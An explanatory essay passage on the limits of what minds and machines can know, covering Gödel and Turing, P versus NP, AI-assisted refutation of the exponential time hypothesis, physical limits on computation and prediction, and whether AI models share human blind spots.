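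Kurt Gödel had proved five years earlier that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, as long as a computer could list the axioms. Turing's result gives a short proof of this, at least for axioms that prove only true statements. If such axioms could prove whether each program stops, a computer could find the answer for any program by checking every possible proof, shortest first. Turing showed that no program can find the answer in every case. So some program runs for ever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does.

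Neither theorem identifies a truth that is beyond every mind. Mathematicians can add an axiom that settles an unprovable statement, although the larger set of axioms then has unprovable statements of its own. They can also prove whether many individual programs stop. In 2024 an online group used a proof assistant to finish proving that the simplest kind of Turing's imaginary machines, when given five internal states, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps before stopping. But other researchers have designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that runs for ever only if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. If they are, Gödel's work implies that nobody can prove from those axioms that the machine never stops.

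The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem makes people superior to any machine. For any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a true statement that the machine cannot prove but a person can apparently see is true. But Gödel showed only that the statement is true if the machine's axioms are consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the person has to know that the axioms are consistent, and mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

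The theorems do not make people inferior to machines either. If a computer could imitate everything a brain does, both have the same limit. Penrose thinks brains use physics that no computer can imitate, but if he is right, engineers might build machines that use it too.

### Easy to check, hard to find

A computer could in principle answer many other questions, but perhaps only by working for an impractically long time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a computer has to look up only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form more than 10²²²⁸ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

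P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Whether the two classes are the same matters for research because finding a proof of a given length is an NP problem. A computer can quickly check a thousand-line proof, but it may have to search through an enormous number of candidates to find one. If P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast enough to use, a machine could find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one.

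Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, though most computer scientists think they differ. Aaronson puts his confidence at 96%, and wrote a day later that he feels "in my bones" that a proof is not far off. Fortnow (2026), in *Respect the P v NP Problem*, does not expect to see one in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. A proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody would think of. As Fortnow explains, theorists have shown that the kind of argument Turing used to rule out infinitely many programs at once is not enough here.

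Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner whether a machine proof of the hypothesis was still several years away, and waking the next morning to the news of Alpöge's proof.

### A limit that was not there

3-SAT, a standard problem in NP, consists of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each of which can be met in up to three ways. For example, a host might have to invite Ann, leave out Bob, or invite Carol. With *n* possible guests, there are 2^*n* guest lists. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst cases grows exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Each extra guest would then multiply the work by at least some fixed factor, on average. Computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis to argue that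 many other problems were hard.

In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the exponential time hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method whose running time eventually grows more slowly than any fixed exponential rate, though not slowly enough to show that P equals NP. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input.

The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem that large. So experts can be wrong about what is hard for every mind, but correcting them may not make any real problem easier. Similarly, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked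 math secrets*, point out that a proof that P equals NP might not give anyone a usable shortcut.

A proof that P and NP differ might also change little in practice, because it would concern the worst cases. Existing programs often solve industrial versions of 3-SAT with millions of variables, since real problems tend to have regularities that a program can use. Fortnow calls a world with most of the benefits of P = NP, but where cryptography stays secure, "Optiland", and he thinks AI has brought us close to it.

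### What the Sun could pay for

Extra computing power helps very little when a program cannot find any regularity to use. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, enough to erase about 4 × 10⁵⁴ (about 2¹⁸¹) bits. A million is about 2²⁰, so a million times more energy would raise the total only to about 2²⁰¹.

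Suppose a computer checks whether 51 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 50 holes, by trying all 50⁵¹ (about 2²⁸⁸) ways of placing them. If it erased one bit per try, it would use as much energy as the Sun gives out in about 10³² years. One year of the Sun's output would be enough to finish the search for 35 pigeons and 34 holes, and a million years' output would be enough for 38 pigeons and 37 holes.

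A child who can count knows that, however many pigeons there are, they cannot each have their own hole if there is one hole too few. In 1985 the computer scientist Armin Haken proved that resolution, the kind of reasoning behind most programs for 3-SAT, needs exponentially many steps to prove this as the number of pigeons grows. Resolution has no step that amounts to counting. With enough pigeons, all the power of the Sun would not be enough to finish the proof by resolution, but a program that has the concept of counting would need almost no energy.

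Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. A reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle use far less energy, though it would still have to take every step. Running an ordinary computer at the temperature of deep space would cut the energy needed about a hundredfold, so the same energy would cover about 2⁷ times as many steps. A quantum computer could search 2²⁸⁸ arrangements in about 2¹⁴⁴ steps, which a year of sunlight might cover. But with 101 pigeons and 100 holes, it would need about 2³³⁵ steps.

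### Systems without a shortcut

Someone who knows a system's exact rules may still have no quicker way to find out what it will do than to follow the rules step by step. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility in *Can AI Solve Science?*. Many of his examples are rows of black and white cells in which a simple rule turns each row into the next.

In one of these systems, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, one can work out that row 1,048,576 (2²⁰) has exactly two black cells without computing the rows before it. In another, called rule 30, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. The result looks random, and Wolfram thinks nobody can find the colour of the middle cell in row 1,048,576 without doing something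 like the work of computing all the rows before it.

Stephen Wolfram believes that much of nature resembles rule 30, a simple program whose later steps apparently can't be predicted without running it, so neither people nor AI will ever "solve science". His view depends on his unproven principle that nearly all complex processes carry out equally sophisticated computations. He also thinks that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that scientists mostly work in these. For example, a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Irreducibility would therefore matter most for questions of detail, and artificial minds might find many pockets that people have missed.

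### What physics puts out of reach

Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because small measurement errors keep multiplying. The astronomer Jacques Laskar estimated that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres today would become 150 million kilometres in 100 million years. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so nobody could say where in its orbit the Earth would be. Measuring ten million times more precisely, to about a thousandth of a millimetre, would extend the forecast by only 70 million years. A cleverer mind could use the measurements better, but their precision would still limit how far ahead it could predict.

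The expansion of the universe limits what any civilisation can reach. Because the expansion is accelerating, a signal that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light-years away, which make up roughly 95% of those in the observable universe. Astronomers can see many of them by light that left long ago, but people here will never learn what is happening there now. The facts they miss are mostly particular ones, since physicists have good reason to think that the same laws hold everywhere.

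Some experiments would need impossible equipment. Hossenfelder reports that physicists would need a collider the size of the Milky Way to test directly how particles scatter when the quantum effects of gravity become strong. By one calculation, a detector as large as Jupiter would not register a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, in the lifetime of the universe. A much better detector would collapse into a black hole.

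She adds that no such limit is certain to be final, because an argument that something is impossible can fail if the theory behind it is wrong. Physicists have proposed less demanding tests that would work if, for example, space had extra dimensions. In 2024 Igor Pikovski and colleagues proposed a different way to detect a graviton, using a very cold metal bar and the strong gravitational waves that LIGO observes. Clever design can therefore replace some experiments that no civilisation could carry out, though nobody can count on this.

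### Would artificial minds have blind spots?

Fodor's argument that a finite mind's structure limits its thoughts applies to machines too, and so does the objection to it, that one computer can run any other's programs. But a machine that could in principle run the right program may never find it, and today's machines have persistent blind spots. For instance, KataGo's developers trained their Go program to resist the encircling tactic that had beaten it, but Tom Tseng and colleagues found in 2024 that a new attacking program still beat it in most games.

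Such a fault is weaker than closure, because more training or a different design might remove it. Experience may be a better candidate for closure. If a machine has no conscious experiences, it cannot know what seeing red is like, though it could still have a complete theory of colour vision.

### Does human writing confine a machine to human ideas?

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so one might expect them to repeat human ideas. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared many models' answers to open-ended requests and found the answers very similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from different companies mostly gave a river or a weaver.

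Training with rewards for correct answers might take models beyond the text they learned from, but in 2025 researchers disagreed about whether it does. Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained this way did better on a first attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when both had hundreds of attempts at each one. This suggests that the rewards made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer and found that it solved some problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts.

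The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence of what such training can achieve. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of a flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly seventy years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that at least five are needed, using a network of 1,581 points that can't be coloured this way with four. When OpenAI's model raised the minimum to six, Gasarch (2026) assumed in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that it had found a larger network.

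The model took an entirely different approach. It first proved that if any colouring with five colours existed, there would also be a better-behaved "weak measurable" one. It then proved that no weak measurable colouring with five colours exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings, in which each colour covers a region with a well-defined area, but had not used them in this way to learn about all colourings.

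The model may only have put a known idea to a new use, but human mathematicians often do the same. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) suspects that 99% of all theorems use mathematics that people already know. He later jokingly suggested, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, that most mathematicians, like AI, merely combine known ideas and write them up badly. Human mathematicians also learn from human writing and form new concepts by building on old ones. A machine can do the same, so its training makes some ideas more likely but doesn't set a fixed limit on the ideas it can reach.

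AI may still be a long way from the ideas it would need. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that OpenAI's October release solved fewer than 10% of the problems the company had given the AI, and brought nobody closer to settling P versus NP. These failures could have many causes. A new concept from a machine would be stronger evidence that machines can go beyond human concepts if mathematicians came to need it for other work, as they came to need Évariste Galois's idea of a group.

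A machine can learn without human examples, as AlphaZero did in chess, but only where it can get reliable feedback some other way. In history or medicine, it would have to learn from human records or collect its own evidence.

### Several kinds of mind

Different minds might make up for one another's gaps. Suppose that each of three kinds of mind cannot grasp a tenth of all truths. If their gaps are unrelated, only one truth in a thousand is beyond all three, but if they share the same gaps, it is still one in ten. Together, the three might also find theories that none could find alone, when a theory needs an idea from each.

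Today's leading AI models probably share many gaps, since they learn from similar text by similar methods. Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis at almost the same time, and later proved Valiant's conjecture at almost the same time too, though part of the reason may be that both companies work on the same famous problems and read the same new results.

People and machines differ more from each other, and can already combine their strengths. A month after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary refutation only 18 pages long. They said that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches (quoted in Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*).

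No collection of minds could overcome the limits of logic. A group of computers that exchange messages amounts to one larger computer, so Turing's theorem applies to it too. A collection of minds also could not cool a machine below absolute zero or send a signal to a galaxy that light cannot reach.

### Finished or stopped?

Progress could also end because little remained to achieve. Nick Bostrom calls a civilisation technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. Engineers can already calculate some of these maximums. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn at most half of the heat into work. If such an engine reached 49%, engineers could gain almost nothing by making it more efficient.

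Technology could be complete in this sense long before knowledge was. Physicists might one day write down all the basic laws of nature, but Gödel's theorem means mathematicians would never run out of statements to settle. Wolfram also expects surprises in science to continue, because people would keep finding new pockets of reducibility. These discoveries could be interesting for ever without making anyone richer or healthier.

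A civilisation with nothing left to discover would look much like one that had stalled for another reason, since neither would invent anything new. In Charles Jones's model of a shrinking population, for example, technology levels off because too few people remain to look for ideas. Adding artificial researchers could distinguish the two cases, because it would restart progress in the civilisation Jones describes but add almost nothing in one that had already made its discoveries. But if all the researchers, human and artificial, had the same blind spots, adding more would produce no discoveries, and the civilisation might wrongly conclude that none remained.

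A proof that nothing better is possible, like the one for matrix multiplication, would be more convincing than a failed search for something better. A proof about engines or other physical technology would be only as reliable as the physics it assumed.
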